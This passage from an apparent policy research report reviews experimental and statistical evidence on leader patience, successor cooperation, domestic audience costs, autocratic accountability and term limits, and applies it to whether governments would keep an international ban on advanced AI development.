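The second column of percentages is probably closer to an AI ban, because a state that complies while its rival builds a decisive system could lose far more than one year's benefit. The ordinary threshold does not depend on S, so it is 1/2 in both cases. But people in experiments respond to S. In a treatment with 20 participants, a continuation probability of 0.75 and a sucker's loss eight times as large as R − P, very few cooperated, although the continuation probability was well above the threshold. In another experiment with the same continuation probability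 and the standard payoffs, an estimated 61 percent of players used grim trigger or tit-for-tat, which copies the partner's last move, and 30 percent always cheated.

Short-serving leaders may therefore need more reassurance about their partner as well as more patience. The laboratory results probably understate the problem, because the players learn after each round whether their partner cheated, while a government might not find out for years.

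### Players who move once and leave

Models of overlapping generations require newcomers to reward predecessors who cooperated. In *Cooperation in An Overlapping Generations Experiment*, Offerman, Potters and Verbon (1998) tested whether 77 people at Tilburg University would do so. Players formed a line and each chose A or B once, after seeing every earlier choice. A player who chose A earned 50 guilders if the next player also chose A and 15 if the next player chose B. A player who chose B earned 70 or 30 guilders in the same two cases. After each choice, the line had a 90 percent chance of continuing.

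Everybody could earn 50 guilders if each player chose A as long as all earlier players had done so. But only 5 of 31 choices (16 percent) were A. In a second group, the experimenters passed on a previous participant's advice to use this strategy and explained why it would pay, and the share rose to 37 percent (11 of 30). Even then, players who chose B earned more on average (42.50 guilders, against 36 for A), because some successors cooperated with people who had cheated and others cheated people who had cooperated.

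Participants also wrote down what they would do in every situation. With the advice, about half planned to reward or punish their predecessors, while 42 percent planned to choose B whatever happened. The published version, *Cooperation in an Overlapping Generations Experiment* (2001), is more pessimistic and reports that most people still ignored history after receiving the advice. When Offerman and colleagues ran the written plans against each other in random order, cooperation in the advised group started at 37 percent and soon fell to 7 percent, below the 18 percent in the group without advice, because one player who always chose B was enough to set off grim trigger in everyone who came later.

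This counts against an AI ban that relies on each president to continue a predecessor's restraint in the hope that later presidents will do the same. But real successors can at least consult files and career officials, whereas the players in Offerman and colleagues' experiment were strangers who did not communicate.

Overlapping careers may not increase cooperation much by themselves. *An experiment on cooperation in ongoing organizations* (2018) compared two-member organisations that replaced one member at a time and two-member organisations that replaced both at once. Newcomers who joined an existing member responded to the organisation's history, but the experiment found at best weak evidence that overlap increased cooperation. It didn't include the promotions, party discipline or professional reputations that might make overlap more effective in a government.

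### Votes that bind a generation

In *Cooperating with the future* (Hauser, Rand and colleagues, 2014), players could not even hope for a reward from their successors. Each group of five Americans, recruited online, received a pool of 100 units, and each member could take up to 20. If the group took 50 or less, the pool refilled for the next group, and if it took more, all later groups got nothing. There was an 80 percent chance that another group would follow. Since the current group gained nothing from a refilled pool, someone with an α of 0 would take all 20 units.

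When people chose individually, 68 percent took no more than their fair share of 10. Yet of the 18 pools for which the game continued to a second group, only 4 survived the first group, and none lasted to the fourth. In another set of games, members voted on how much to take and everyone received the median amount. All 20 pools in that set survived for as long as the game continued.

Much of the difference comes from how many people must show restraint. Suppose each person has a 68 percent chance of wanting 10 units and otherwise wants 20. If each takes what they want, the pool survives only if all five want 10, which has a 15 percent chance. If the median vote decides, only three need to want 10, and the pool's chance of surviving is 81 percent. The vote also reassured people that others wouldn't undo their sacrifice, and the share who chose restraint rose to 88 percent, which raises the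 pool's chance to 99 percent.

The closest equivalent for an AI ban is a rule that a president can't withdraw without the legislature's consent, which would let a moderately far-sighted majority overrule an impatient leader. But the calculation treats the five votes as independent. If party loyalty made all five vote the same way, the chance of restraint would fall to 68 percent, the same as for one person deciding alone.

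The vote also has to bind everybody. When Hauser and colleagues let two of the five players ignore it, most of the benefit disappeared. In simulations that drew on the participants' decisions, 84 percent of pools survived 15 generations under a fully binding vote, compared with 1.5 percent under a partially binding one. A computer enforced the result in the game, but a legislature could vote to keep an AI ban and still fail to stop a secret military project.

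Shortening the horizon had little effect under voting. Each 0.1 reduction in the chance that another group would follow lowered a pool's chance of survival by about 5 percentage points. Making restraint more expensive had a larger effect. Requiring the group to leave another 10 units in the pool lowered the chance of survival by about 15 points. The experiment therefore shows that many people have an α above 0 when restraint costs them around 50 cents. It can't show how many would give up a military advantage, and it had no rival country that might exploit their restraint.

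A group can also have present bias even if each member discounts consistently. Imagine two ministers with annual discount factors of 0.9 and 0.5 who give their preferences equal weight. Together they value a unit of benefit at 0.70 if it comes next year and 0.53 if it comes the year after, so their joint discount factor is 0.70 for the first year and 0.76 for the second. By the eleventh year it is 0.90, because the impatient minister gives almost no weight to benefits that far away. As those later years get closer, the pair will discount them more steeply and regret its earlier plans.

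In *Present Bias and Collective Dynamic Choice in the Lab*, Jackson and Yariv (2014) prove that adding up people's preferences always produces present bias if their patience differs at all. They then asked participants to act as social planners and choose a common stream of payments for a group. Three quarters of the planners showed present bias, and fewer than 2 percent were consistent over time. According to an earlier version of the paper, *Collective Dynamic Choice* (Jackson and Yariv, 2011), every efficient way of combining the preferences of people who differ in patience is inconsistent over time unless one person dictates the result.

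These planners did not face elections, so a cabinet or a politburo might also keep putting off the costs of an AI ban, even if its members expected to stay for decades. The size of the bias would depend on how much the members' patience differs, and colleagues who rose through the same party may differ less than volunteers do.

### Replacing the person who enforces the rules

Unlike these experiments, a study in the AEA RCT Registry (2026), where economists record their designs in advance, replaces a leader while the rest of the group stays in place. Three contributors choose how much costly effort to put into a joint task, on a scale from 0 to 100. A fourth person, the leader, sees the group's average effort and a signal about each contributor that is right 70 percent of the time. The leader can then reward or punish individuals, at some personal cost.

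After 10 of the 20 rounds, half the groups get a new leader with the same powers but no record of whom the old one rewarded or punished. The main test compares effort in rounds 8 to 10 with effort in rounds 11 to 13. The researchers plan to recruit at least 320 people in 80 groups. The registry listed the study as ongoing on 12 June 2026 and gave no results.

The design could separate the effect of losing a particular person from the effect of weaker rules, which is rarely possible with historical cases. It is closer to a new president taking over domestic enforcement of a ban than to one deciding whether to break it. The contributors resemble AI companies or government agencies under one authority, not rival states. The replacement also hasn't campaigned against the predecessor's policy.

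### The patience of policy elites

Experiments on students may be a poor guide to how presidents decide. Hafner-Burton, LeVeck and colleagues (2014), in *Decision Maker Preferences for International Legal Cooperation*, gave the same tasks to 509 students and 92 members of the American policy elite, including former members of Congress, senior trade negotiators and business executives. The elites were 52 years old on average and had 21 years of experience in business or government strategy.

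The researchers measured patience by offering each person 20 choices between $100 within 30 days and a larger sum within 60 days, and they paid a few participants chosen by lottery. The elites were clearly more patient than the students, though the two groups overlapped considerably. The task is better for ranking people by patience than for measuring their discount factors, because many students would wait the extra month only for more than $110, and at that rate $100 would have to grow to over $300 in a year.

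Participants then considered an imaginary trade agreement. The most patient students wanted to invite more countries to the negotiations than the least patient did, by about a third of a category on a four-category scale. But patience had no detectable effect on whether people would join the agreement. The most and least patient students differed by about 3 percentage points, which could easily be chance, and adding the elites didn't change the result.

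Enforcement and strategic thinking mattered more than patience. Telling people that the agreement had an enforcement mechanism raised their stated likelihood of joining by about 5 points. The students who thought hardest about how others would act, which the researchers measured with a number-guessing game, were 11 points more likely to join. Hafner-Burton and colleagues suggest that patience may have had little effect because their description didn't say how long all the benefits would take to arrive.

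This is the only experiment here with people who have held jobs like those of the officials who would negotiate an AI ban. It suggests that such people have a fairly high personal δ, but they could still be impatient in office. The experiment doesn't measure q, because a former senator answering a survey has no seat to lose, or α, because participants chose between two payments to themselves. Participants also decided only whether to join an agreement, not whether to cheat on one.

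Better evidence will be hard to collect. Overall, almost 20 percent of those invited responded, with the help of personal introductions, but nobody replied when the researchers sent the same invitation to congressional staff who didn't know them. Hafner-Burton (2021), in *Elite decisionmaking and international law*, adds that many elites can't accept the payments that experimenters usually offer.

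### When a longer horizon breaks the bargain

Models of conflict imply that patience can also make rivals fight. Tingley (2011), in *The Dark Side of the Future*, tested one such model with 72 students. In each round, one player proposed how to divide a dollar, and the responder could accept or fight. Fighting cost each player 20 cents, and the winner kept the whole dollar in every remaining round. The responder had a 70 percent chance of winning a fight in the first round but a 30 percent chance later.

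A responder who expects the game to continue should fight at once, before the advantage disappears. If the chance of another round is 0.7, the model predicts that responders will reject every first-round offer, even the whole dollar. If the chance is 0.3, they should accept 73 cents. Among players with some experience of the game, responders rejected 63 percent of first-round offers under the long horizon and 51 percent under the short one. For offers of at least 70 cents, the figures were 61 and 35 percent. Responders fought more under the long horizon, as the model predicts, but short-horizon players fought far more than predicted, partly because proposers offered too little.

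A country that leads in AI and expects its rival to catch up during a pause is in a similar position to the responder in Tingley's game. The responder fights if its discount factor is above 0.5, so a leader with an effective discount factor of 0.776 would fight, just as a patient state would. Only a leader much closer to leaving office would accept the deal.

The result depends on how far power shifts. If the rival's chance of winning starts at 30 percent, as in the experiment, the patient state can accept a deal only if that chance will rise to no more than 31 percent. The leader with a factor of 0.776 can accept a rise to 40 percent. Negotiators who want patient governments to keep a ban would therefore have to stop the weaker side from gaining power, for example by capping its computing power as well as its research. The danger may be smaller in a real AI race, because a fight in this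 game cost only 20 cents and always produced a winner.

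## Survey experiments on the political price of breaking an agreement

Unlike elected leaders, the players in these laboratory games did not have to answer to voters after cheating. Fearon (1994) built a theory of crises on this accountability in *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes*. In the model, two leaders confront each other in public, and each repeatedly chooses whether to attack, escalate or back down. A leader who backs down suffers an audience cost, which grows as the confrontation continues. The leader with the stronger domestic audience is less likely to back down, and Fearon expected democracies to have the stronger audiences.

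Other scholars extended the idea from threats to treaties, so a leader who publicly signs an AI ban and then breaks it should also face a political penalty at home. The penalty can come while the leader is still in office, so it can deter even someone whose after-office weight, α, is 0, without making them more patient.

### The size and timing of the penalty

Call the audience cost A. If voters learn of a breach at once, cheating yields T − A in the first year instead of T. For a leader with a constant discount factor x, compliance pays when

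A ≥ (T − R) − x(R − P)/(1 − x).

A leader in the last year in office with an α of 0 has an effective discount factor x of 0, and so needs an audience cost A of at least 1 at the standard payoffs. The leader with an x of 0.776 needs no audience cost at those payoffs, but needs one of at least 3.5 if T rises to 10.

Secrecy delays the penalty. In the earlier game with a detection lag of L years, the audience cost arrives with a weight of only x^L, and compliance requires

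A ≥ [(T − R) − (T − P)x^L] / [x^L(1 − x)].

If cheating takes three years to detect and carries no audience cost, it is worth 13.68 units to the leader with an annual discount factor of 0.776, while complying is worth 13.39. An immediate penalty of 0.29 units would cancel the difference. A penalty three years later is weighted by 0.47, so it would have to be 0.63 units. There is also a 49 percent chance that the leader will have left office by then, leaving voters with only the party to punish.

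A penalty of 0.63 is small. If the value of office, Ψ, is 4, a leader exposed after three years still gets 6 units a year while in office (P + Ψ). Each percentage-point fall in the chance of staying in office into the next year means an expected loss of about 0.26 units, so a fall of about 2 points would be enough to match the penalty. The table gives the audience cost needed at exposure, with the equivalent fall in the retention probability in brackets. In the last column, T is 10 in every year before exposure.

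| Years before exposure | Audience cost needed, T = 4 | Audience cost needed, T = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | 4.6 (18 points) |
| 3 | 0.63 (2 points) | 31 (impossible) |
| 5 | 6.9 (27 points) | 75 (impossible) |

The harshest penalty voters can impose is certain removal, a loss of about 21 units for this leader. That is enough to deter a modest breach that stays hidden for a few years, but not a very profitable one.

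### Empty threats and promises to hold back

*Domestic Audience Costs in International Relations* (Tomz 2007) reports experiments in which Americans read about a country that invaded its neighbour. Some read that the US president had stayed out from the start, and others that the president had threatened to use force and then done nothing. Disapproval was about 16 percentage points higher in the second group. The reaction appeared throughout the population, especially among politically active people.

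The political penalty for backing down also rose with the level of escalation. But Trager and Vavreck (2011), in *The Political Costs of Crisis Bargaining*, point out that it rose only when the president backed down after fighting had begun. Tomz found no evidence that presidents could control the size of the penalty before then. If treaties work the same way, a president can't make an AI ban much more binding by promising more emphatically to keep it.

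An empty threat makes a president inconsistent, but some people also dislike the threat itself. Kertzer and Brutger (2016) designed an experiment to separate these two reactions in *Decomposing Audience Costs*. They conclude that earlier experiments may have overestimated how much people care about inconsistency, and that the balance between the two reactions depends heavily on who the leader's supporters are.

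*What is the mechanism underlying audience costs?* (2019) adds a third reaction, to apparent incompetence, and finds that it accounts for the largest part of the penalty. People think less of a leader who fails to get the outcome they wanted. Such voters would punish a president whose secret AI programme failed but be lenient toward one whose breakout succeeded, so a leader confident of success would have little to fear from them.

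Tomz found preliminary evidence that people punish empty threats because they care about the reputation of the country or its leader. *Why Audiences (Mostly) Don't Care about Reputation in Foreign Policy* (Duck of Minerva, 2019) describes a later test that casts doubt on this. Americans also disapproved of foreign leaders who backed down, although America's reputation was not at stake. The penalty was smaller for foreign leaders, but almost entirely because respondents thought less of foreign leaders who stayed out of the crisis than of American leaders who did.

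An AI ban is a promise to hold back, so breaking one resembles entering a war after promising to stay out. Levy and colleagues (2015), in *Commitment and Consistency in Audience Costs Theory*, found that a president who broke such a promise lost support, though less than one who made an empty threat. They attribute part of the difference to how the public treats new information. *Backing Out but Backing In Audience Costs?* (2022) repeated the experiment in the summer of 2021 and again found a penalty for empty threats, but none for breaking a promise to stay out. The evidence of a political penalty is therefore weaker for breaking the kind of promise an AI ban contains than for making empty threats, although a signed treaty may bind a president more than a one-sided statement.

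### Broken trade agreements and missed climate pledges

Two experiments directly tested the effect of breaking an agreement. For *Promises or Policies?*, Chaudoin (2012) recruited about 3,500 Americans through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. They read that the president had restricted imports of metal brackets from Europe to protect an American manufacturer. Some also read that the restrictions violated free-trade agreements and that Europe would sue at the World Trade Organization. The table shows how many approved of the president's decision, by their views on trade.

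| View of free trade | Approval, breach not mentioned | Approval, breach mentioned | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| In favour | 57.6% | 52.4% | −5.2 |
| No opinion | 73.5% | 59.5% | −14.0 |
| Against | 95.2% | 88.9% | −6.3 |
| Whole sample | 68.8% | 58.0% | −10.8 |

Chaudoin concludes that a broken promise matters mainly to people who have no opinion on the policy itself. Supporters of free trade already oppose trade restrictions, and its opponents don't mind breaking a rule to get them.

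This comparison is weaker than it looks, because only the result for the whole sample is clearly distinguishable from chance and the gap between 14.0 and 5.2 is about one standard error, judging by the reported p-values. A follow-up supports the conclusion better. News of the breach lowered approval by 2.4 points among respondents who had first answered questions linking trade to American job losses, compared with about 10 points among the rest.

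In another follow-up, about 500 people read either no objection to breaking the agreement or one of three: that the country would be going back on its word, that Europe would retaliate, or that the restrictions were illegal. Each objection lowered approval by 10 to 12 points, although the first objection's effect narrowly missed statistical significance. Warning voters about China's response might therefore work as well for defenders of an AI ban as appealing to national honour.

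In *The Effects of Naming and Shaming on Public Support for Compliance*, Tingley and Tomz (2022) asked 2,884 Americans to imagine that the United States had joined the Paris Agreement on climate change and pledged to cut carbon emissions by 25 percent. Each then read that the government had either passed no new laws, cut emissions by 5 percent, or kept the pledge in full. Half the respondents also read that many countries had said the United States should be ashamed.

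| What the government did | Approval without foreign criticism | Approval with foreign criticism |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 17% | 16% |
| Cut emissions by 5 percent | 64% | 42% |
| Cut emissions by 25 percent | 73% | 70% |

Without foreign criticism, the government gained only 9 points by keeping the whole pledge instead of a fifth of it. If other countries criticised it only when it fell short, it gained about 30 points. The gain rose from 8 to 32 points among Democrats and from 7 to 22 among Republicans, so criticism gave a president of either party a reason to comply. Criticism from non-allies worked about as well as criticism from allies.

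Governments can limit the loss of approval by how they respond to foreign criticism. Criticism of the 5 percent cut lowered approval by 22 points, but by only 8 if the government apologised and promised to do more. If it told other countries not to meddle, approval fell by 16 points.

Everyone in the experiment read that the United States had made the pledge, so the 17 percent approval for doing nothing does not show how much breaking a promise reduces approval. Many of those who disapproved may simply have wanted lower emissions. A companion paper, *International Commitments and Domestic Opinion* (2019), compares scenarios with and without membership. Support for policies to control emissions was much higher when the United States had joined the agreement, even though its goals were voluntary. Signing an AI ban might similarly win over some people who would not have asked for one.

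Under an AI ban, public criticism might matter most for small violations, such as a training run slightly above the limit. Without such criticism, voters might give a president credit for mostly complying. An inspectorate could change that if it published its findings, but not if it reported only to governments. The comparison with climate is imperfect, because a country that cuts emissions by 5 percent has still done some good, whereas one that keeps all but one of its data centres under the limit may have defeated the purpose of the ban. Tingley and Tomz also asked about approval of policies, and they note that the effect on a particular politician might have been smaller.

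### Why historians find so few audience costs

Survey respondents judge a broken promise a minute after reading about it. In *The Cost of Empty Threats*, Snyder and Borghard (2011) looked for the same disapproval in real crises since 1945, including Suez, the Cuban missile crisis and the Iran hostage crisis, and found hardly any. They give four reasons. Leaders avoid threats that would tie their hands. The public cares more about a policy's results than about consistency. It also cares about national honour whether or not anyone made a threat. And authoritarian opponents don't see democratic politics the way audience-cost theory requires.

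They found no case in which a dovish public punished a leader for failing to carry out a threat. In the few cases where audience costs appeared, the public already wanted a hard line. Marc Trachtenberg's 2012 study of a dozen great-power crises also found no evidence of audience costs, according to Wikipedia's article *Audience cost*.

Supporters of the theory reply that the historical record leaves out the heaviest penalties, because a leader who expects a heavy penalty for an empty threat won't make one. The same problem would arise with an AI ban. If fear of voters kept a president from cheating, nobody could observe how those voters would have responded to cheating.

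In *Audience Costs and the Dynamics of War and Peace*, Crisman-Cox and Gibilisco (2018) tried to avoid this problem by estimating audience costs for 125 countries, choosing the values that made a model of disputes best fit the historical record. They found that audience costs encourage leaders to stand firm once a dispute has begun. Countries with higher audience costs also start more disputes, because they expect the other side to give way. But the estimates are only as good as the model, which assumes that audience costs exist and estimates only their size.

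The critics' first point applies less to treaties than to threats. A president can threaten a rival with unspecified consequences, but an AI ban would have to set a numerical limit on computing power, and it would be hard to pass off exceeding that limit as compliance. Their second point applies to treaties at least as strongly as to threats. If most voters came to believe that their country was losing the AI race, few of them would punish a president for leaving the race later than planned or rejoining it early.

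### Who would notice a broken AI ban

Voters can punish a leader for breaking an agreement only if they are paying attention. Kreps, Saunders and Schultz (2018), in *The Ratification Premium*, cite a Pew survey from December 2010, just before the Senate voted on New START, a treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear weapons. Most Americans supported the treaty, but 52 percent had heard only a little about it and 31 percent had heard nothing.

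Finke thinks public support for limiting AI development is plausible in countries with data, such as the United States and Britain, but notes that there is little data for most others. An audience cost requires much more than support in a poll. Voters would have to know that the ban existed, hear that their own government had broken it, and care enough to change their vote.

The two conditions for a large penalty may also conflict. In Chaudoin's experiment, the people who reacted most to a broken agreement had no opinion on the policy, and such people are probably the least likely to follow news about it. If 17 percent of voters pay close attention, the highest share consistent with the New START survey, and a breach lowers approval among them by 14 points, the president's overall approval falls by about 2 points. If AI became so prominent that everyone heard about the breach but had already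 taken a side, the loss would be 5 or 6 points. These figures are based on reactions to a trade dispute, and a breach that frightened people could lower approval far more.

*Audience, agenda setting, and issue salience in international negotiations* argues that when the public isn't paying attention, the audience shrinks to interest groups and people who follow the issue closely. For an AI ban, that audience would include AI companies and their investors, many of whom would gain from a breach, and members of Congress who specialise in defence.

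Kreps and colleagues study specialist legislators using a formal model and two pairs of nuclear treaties rather than a survey. Most legislators can't tell whether a rival will comply, so they look to better-informed colleagues. A president known to favour arms cuts has a credibility problem, because such a president might sign even if the rival were going to cheat. Endorsements from hawkish specialists solve this problem, and the president can secure them by making concessions. Barack Obama won ratification of New START by agreeing to a major modernisation of nuclear weapons, while George W. Bush had no trouble getting a similar treaty through the Senate.

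This suggests that an AI ban could win support in both parties without much public interest, but a president seen as soft on China might have to promise more spending on military technology that the ban doesn't cover. Once hawkish senators had endorsed the ban, a later president who broke it would find it harder to dismiss their criticism as naive. But those senators could also be the first to excuse a breach if they came to believe that China was cheating.

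Researchers could measure this kind of accountability with an experiment like those on trade and climate. A poll that asks only whether people favour slowing down AI cannot measure it. Some respondents would read that the president had signed a ban and then resumed the AI development it prohibited, and others that the president had resumed the same development with no ban in place. The difference in approval between the two groups would be the audience cost. Researchers could then vary whether the resumed development succeeded and whether the president first accused China of cheating.

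### Accusing the other side first

The obvious excuse for breaking an agreement would be to accuse the other side of breaking it first. Snyder and Borghard list several ways leaders escape a commitment, such as arguing that the opponent's action was not the kind they had threatened to punish. A treaty gives leaders a better excuse, because most people think an agreement no longer binds one side once the other has broken it.

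Whether the excuse works depends on how often voters expect such accusations to be true. Suppose they think there is a 10 percent chance that China is cheating, and they expect a president to accuse China whenever it cheats and also 30 percent of the time when it doesn't, to escape the ban. An accusation should then raise their estimate only to 27 percent (0.10 out of 0.37), so most would suspect an excuse.

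Now suppose that independent inspectors would confirm 80 percent of true accusations and 5 percent of false ones. If they confirm this one, the estimate rises to 86 percent. If they don't, it falls to 7 percent. Inspectors therefore protect an honest president responding to a real violation and expose a dishonest one. The probabilities are invented, but they illustrate why a ban that relied only on national intelligence would leave voters with little basis for punishing anybody. Partisans might still believe their own president whatever the inspectors found.

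### Autocrats who answer to other officials

Weeks (2008), in *Autocratic Audience Costs*, argues that most autocrats depend on senior officials who can punish them by removing them from office, much as voters can remove an elected leader. Three conditions have to hold: the officials must be able and willing to act together, they must disapprove when the leader breaks a commitment, and foreign governments must be able to see that removal is possible. In data on military disputes, Weeks found that democracies were no better at signalling their resolve than most kinds of autocracy.

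Acting together is the hardest part, because no official wants to be the only one to move against the leader. Suppose that an official gains 5 units by joining a successful plot, loses 10 by joining a failed one, and gains or loses nothing by staying out. The official joins only if the chance of success is at least 2/3. If the leader can raise the loss from failure to 45 units, through prison or worse, the chance must be at least 90 percent. Control of the security services therefore helps the leader by making plots both more dangerous and easier to discover.

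Nikita Khrushchev lacked that control in 1964. The men who removed him first secured the support of the KGB and of majorities in the party's leading bodies, and Khrushchev had no police force of his own to warn him. Nearly all the top officials kept their posts after his fall, so they had little to lose from it. Weeks contrasts this with personalist regimes such as Saddam Hussein's, in which the leader watches the elite and fills high offices with relatives and loyalists who would fall with him.

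China under Jiang Zemin and Hu Jintao looked more like the Soviet Union after Stalin, with regular successions and power shared among senior officials. Under Xi Jinping it has moved towards personalist rule. In October 2025 the party expelled nine senior military officers, including He Weidong, a vice-chairman of the commission that runs the armed forces. An official who saw this would need to be very sure of success before challenging Xi for breaking an AI ban.

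Even officials who could punish Xi for breaking an agreement might not want to. Many may see AI as a source of national power and would object less to a secret breakout than to being caught. Washington also couldn't easily tell whether these officials were able to punish Xi, and a penalty that foreigners can't see does nothing to reassure them. American negotiators would be unwise to count on an audience cost in Beijing while Xi is in power.

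A successor to Xi might be easier to hold to account, because a new general secretary who needed the Politburo's support would have more to fear from colleagues who wanted to keep the ban. But Weeks also excludes unstable autocracies from the general finding, because foreigners can't judge who has the power to remove whom. The United States would most want reassurance in the first years after Xi, which might also be when this accountability is hardest to see.

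## Statistical studies of leaders, term limits and kept agreements

Cross-national studies cover real leaders rather than the hypothetical presidents used in experiments, but they cannot change one thing at a time, and nobody assigned the leaders at random to short or long stays in office. Researchers have used these data to test three easily confused claims: that short horizons make leaders break agreements, that the wish for re-election deters leaders from breaking them, and that a change in who supports a government matters more than a change of leader. The outcomes studied are military disputes, trade, alliances, votes at the United Nations, financial commitments, seizures of foreign property and membership of international organisations, but not decades-long bans on a technology.

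### Presidents who can't run again

Democracies rarely fight each other, a pattern called the democratic peace. In *Democratic peace and electoral accountability*, Conconi, Sahuguet and Zanardi (2014) asked whether this holds when a leader can't be re-elected. They recorded the term limits of 177 countries from 1816 to 2001 and combined them with data on interstate conflicts. They found that democracies whose leaders faced a binding term limit were as prone to conflict as autocracies.

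When Conconi and colleagues later built a model to explain this result, they used the same data to calculate how likely different pairs of countries were to have a militarised dispute (a threat, display or use of force) in any one year.

| Pair of countries | Chance of a dispute in a year | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Two autocracies | 0.57% | 0.04 |
| One democracy and one autocracy | 0.63% | 0.16 |
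| Two democracies without term limits | 0.16% | 0.04 |
| Two democracies, at least one leader in a first term | 0.24% | 0.06 |
| Two democracies, at least one leader in a last term | 0.53% | 0.11 |

At these rates, two democracies without term limits would have a 3 percent chance of at least one dispute in 20 years, and a pair that always had a leader in a last term would have a 10 percent chance. The rate for last terms is statistically indistinguishable from the rate for autocracies, but that doesn't prove the two are equal, because the margin of error for last terms runs from about 0.3 to 0.75 percent.

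The comparison between countries with and without term limits is the weaker part of the evidence because most democracies without term limits have prime ministers and differ from presidential democracies in many other ways. The analysis controls for distance, shared borders, alliances, military balance, major-power status and the year, but not for every lasting difference between countries.

Comparing first and last terms is more convincing because both occur under the same kind of constitution. The gap between 0.24 and 0.53 percent is a little over two standard errors if we treat the two estimates as independent. But leaders in a second term aren't a random sample of those who served a first. They have won twice, have more experience, and may still have quarrels from their first term.

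We can learn little from these figures about the United States and China, which are a mixed pair. Conconi and colleagues separate first and last terms only for pairs of democracies, so the 0.63 percent for mixed pairs combines leaders who can run again with leaders who can't.

Zeigler, Pierskalla and Mazumder (2013), in *War and the Reelection Motive*, come closer to the American case. They studied 48 democracies with term limits between 1976 and 2000 and asked how often each started a dispute with another country, democratic or not. To keep the comparison fair, they left out democracies without term limits and looked mainly at neighbours and major powers. Leaders started a dispute in about 1 percent of the 7,381 cases, each covering one country's behaviour towards another in one year. Being in a final term raised the chance by 0.6 percentage points.

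That proportional increase is large but imprecise, because it is based on only about 74 disputes. In the standard model, a final term roughly doubles the odds of starting a dispute, with a margin of error from a slight decrease to nearly a fivefold increase. A second model, which gives each pair of countries its own baseline, estimates the increase at about 60 percent, with a margin of error that excludes zero. Zeigler and colleagues acknowledge that term limits are not randomly assigned, so an unmeasured factor could explain both the limits and the disputes.

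If the effect carried over in full to an AI ban, and the risk of exit were 10 percent in a term when the president can run again, the risk would be 16 percent in a last term. A ban that spanned five terms, two of them last terms, would then have a 51 percent chance of surviving, compared with 59 percent if every president could run again. That difference matters, but even if every president could run again, the ban would have a 41 percent chance of ending.

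### A contrary result

Carter and Nordstrom (2017) reached the opposite conclusion in *Term Limits, Leader Preferences, and Interstate Conflict*. Using a new measure of term limits for each leader in each year, they found that lame ducks, leaders barred from serving another term, started fewer conflicts on average than leaders who could run again. The decrease appeared among dovish leaders but not hawkish ones.

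Part of the disagreement may come from what each team counted. Conconi and colleagues recorded whether a dispute occurred, but not who started it. If rivals start more disputes with lame ducks, the total can rise even while lame ducks start fewer. Zeigler and colleagues tested this possibility. They found no clear effect of a final term on being targeted in their standard model, but they found an increase in the model with separate baselines. This explanation can't reconcile Carter and Nordstrom's results with those of Zeigler and colleagues, because both teams counted the disputes that leaders started.

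The split between hawks and doves suggests another explanation, which is that leaders who no longer need votes may act more on personal conviction. If so, the effect of a last term differs between leaders, and averages will depend on which leaders are in the sample. A president who sincerely feared superintelligence might keep an AI ban more faithfully in a second term, when he or she no longer needed to look tough on China, but one who had accepted the ban only to win an election might drop it.

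### What re-election deters

Elections can also reward aggression. In Zeigler and colleagues' data, a recession raised the chance that a leader who could run again would start a dispute by about 0.4 points, which fits the old suspicion that politicians use foreign quarrels to distract voters. Recessions had no clear effect on leaders in a final term. Being in a final term raised the chance of starting a dispute by 1 point outside recessions but had no clear effect during them.

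According to Zeigler and colleagues, Hess and Orphanides found that between 1953 and 1988 the probability of the United States going to war in a given year was about 30 percent, but 60 percent if the economy was in recession and the president could still run again. The sample covers only 36 years, and later attempts to reproduce such findings have had mixed results.

Evidence on the timing of disputes is also divided. Gaubatz found in 1991 that democracies tend to become involved in disputes early in the electoral cycle, which is consistent with approaching elections making leaders careful. But several studies of American presidents found more use of force shortly before elections. An approaching election could likewise strengthen or weaken a leader's commitment to an AI ban, because voters who feared a catastrophe would punish a leader for breaking it, while voters who feared losing to China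 might demand that the leader break it.

Voters don't reliably choose peaceful leaders either. *The Relationships between Political Survival and Crisis Initiation*, published in the Journal of Politics, reports that when a crisis is likely, hawks are less likely than doves to lose office, and new leaders tend to be more hawkish than the ones they replace. This is hard to reconcile with models in which citizens remove leaders who break the peace. It also makes the statistics harder to interpret, because a dangerous year can produce both a hawkish leader and a dispute without either causing the other.

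Elections may not be the main restraint on democratic leaders. When researchers measure each kind of accountability separately, elections have the weakest link to the democratic peace, behind legislatures, courts and civil society. A president in a last term still faces those other checks.

Term limits may matter more for threats than for attacks. Conconi and colleagues cite work by Haynes on disputes that presidential democracies started after the Second World War. Targets were more likely to resist threats from lame ducks, whose resolve they doubted, although Zeigler and colleagues note that Haynes found no clear effect on how the crises ended. An AI ban depends on each side believing that the other would respond to a breakout, so a rival might think a president's last years are a good time to test whether the president would respond.

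The wish for re-election probably deters some leaders from starting some conflicts. The first-term comparison and the study of 48 democracies both support this, but Carter and Nordstrom's result directly challenges it, and the recession findings show that the effect can disappear.

### Leaders who expect to lose office

These results don't show that a short horizon by itself makes a leader break agreements. A term limit shortens the leader's remaining time in office, but it also removes the chance that voters will punish bad behaviour, and either effect could produce the results. A better test would compare the first and last years of final terms, since the leader can't be re-elected in either case but has less time left in the last year.

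Chiozza and Goemans (2003) estimated each leader's risk of losing office and used it to predict behaviour. According to a summary by Zeigler and colleagues, leaders were less likely to start an international crisis when their risk of losing office was higher, and more likely to lose office when the risk of a crisis was higher.

If starting a crisis counts as defection, the first finding is the opposite of what the simple discounting model predicts. But it fits a model in which the harm from defecting comes early, as it does in a debt default or a slow breakout. An insecure leader may be unable to withstand the political damage of a crisis.

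The second finding shows why expected time in office is a poor measure of patience. Leaders' actions affect how long they stay in office, so a leader who expects to lose office over a crisis will avoid it, and the data will show an insecure leader behaving well. Cooperation can also prolong a leader's tenure. Autocrats who sign more bilateral investment treaties tend to stay in office longer, but democratic leaders do not. If long-serving autocrats were found to sign and keep more agreements, the agreements might therefore have lengthened their tenure, rather than long tenure having led to the agreements.

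Secure leaders also differ from insecure ones in ways that have nothing to do with the future. Suppose half of all new leaders are prudent, break an agreement in 2 percent of years and have a retention probability, q, of 0.9. The other half are reckless, break one in 10 percent of years and have a q of 0.7. New leaders as a group break agreements in 6 percent of years. After five years, 78 percent of the survivors are prudent, and the group's rate has fallen to 3.8 percent. Leaders who last longer look more trustworthy, although no individual has become more patient or otherwise changed.

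Researchers can adjust for age, wealth, regime type and past conflict, but they can't directly observe prudence or the after-office weight, α. A leader who expects to leave next year but cares about the country's future would therefore count as having a short horizon.

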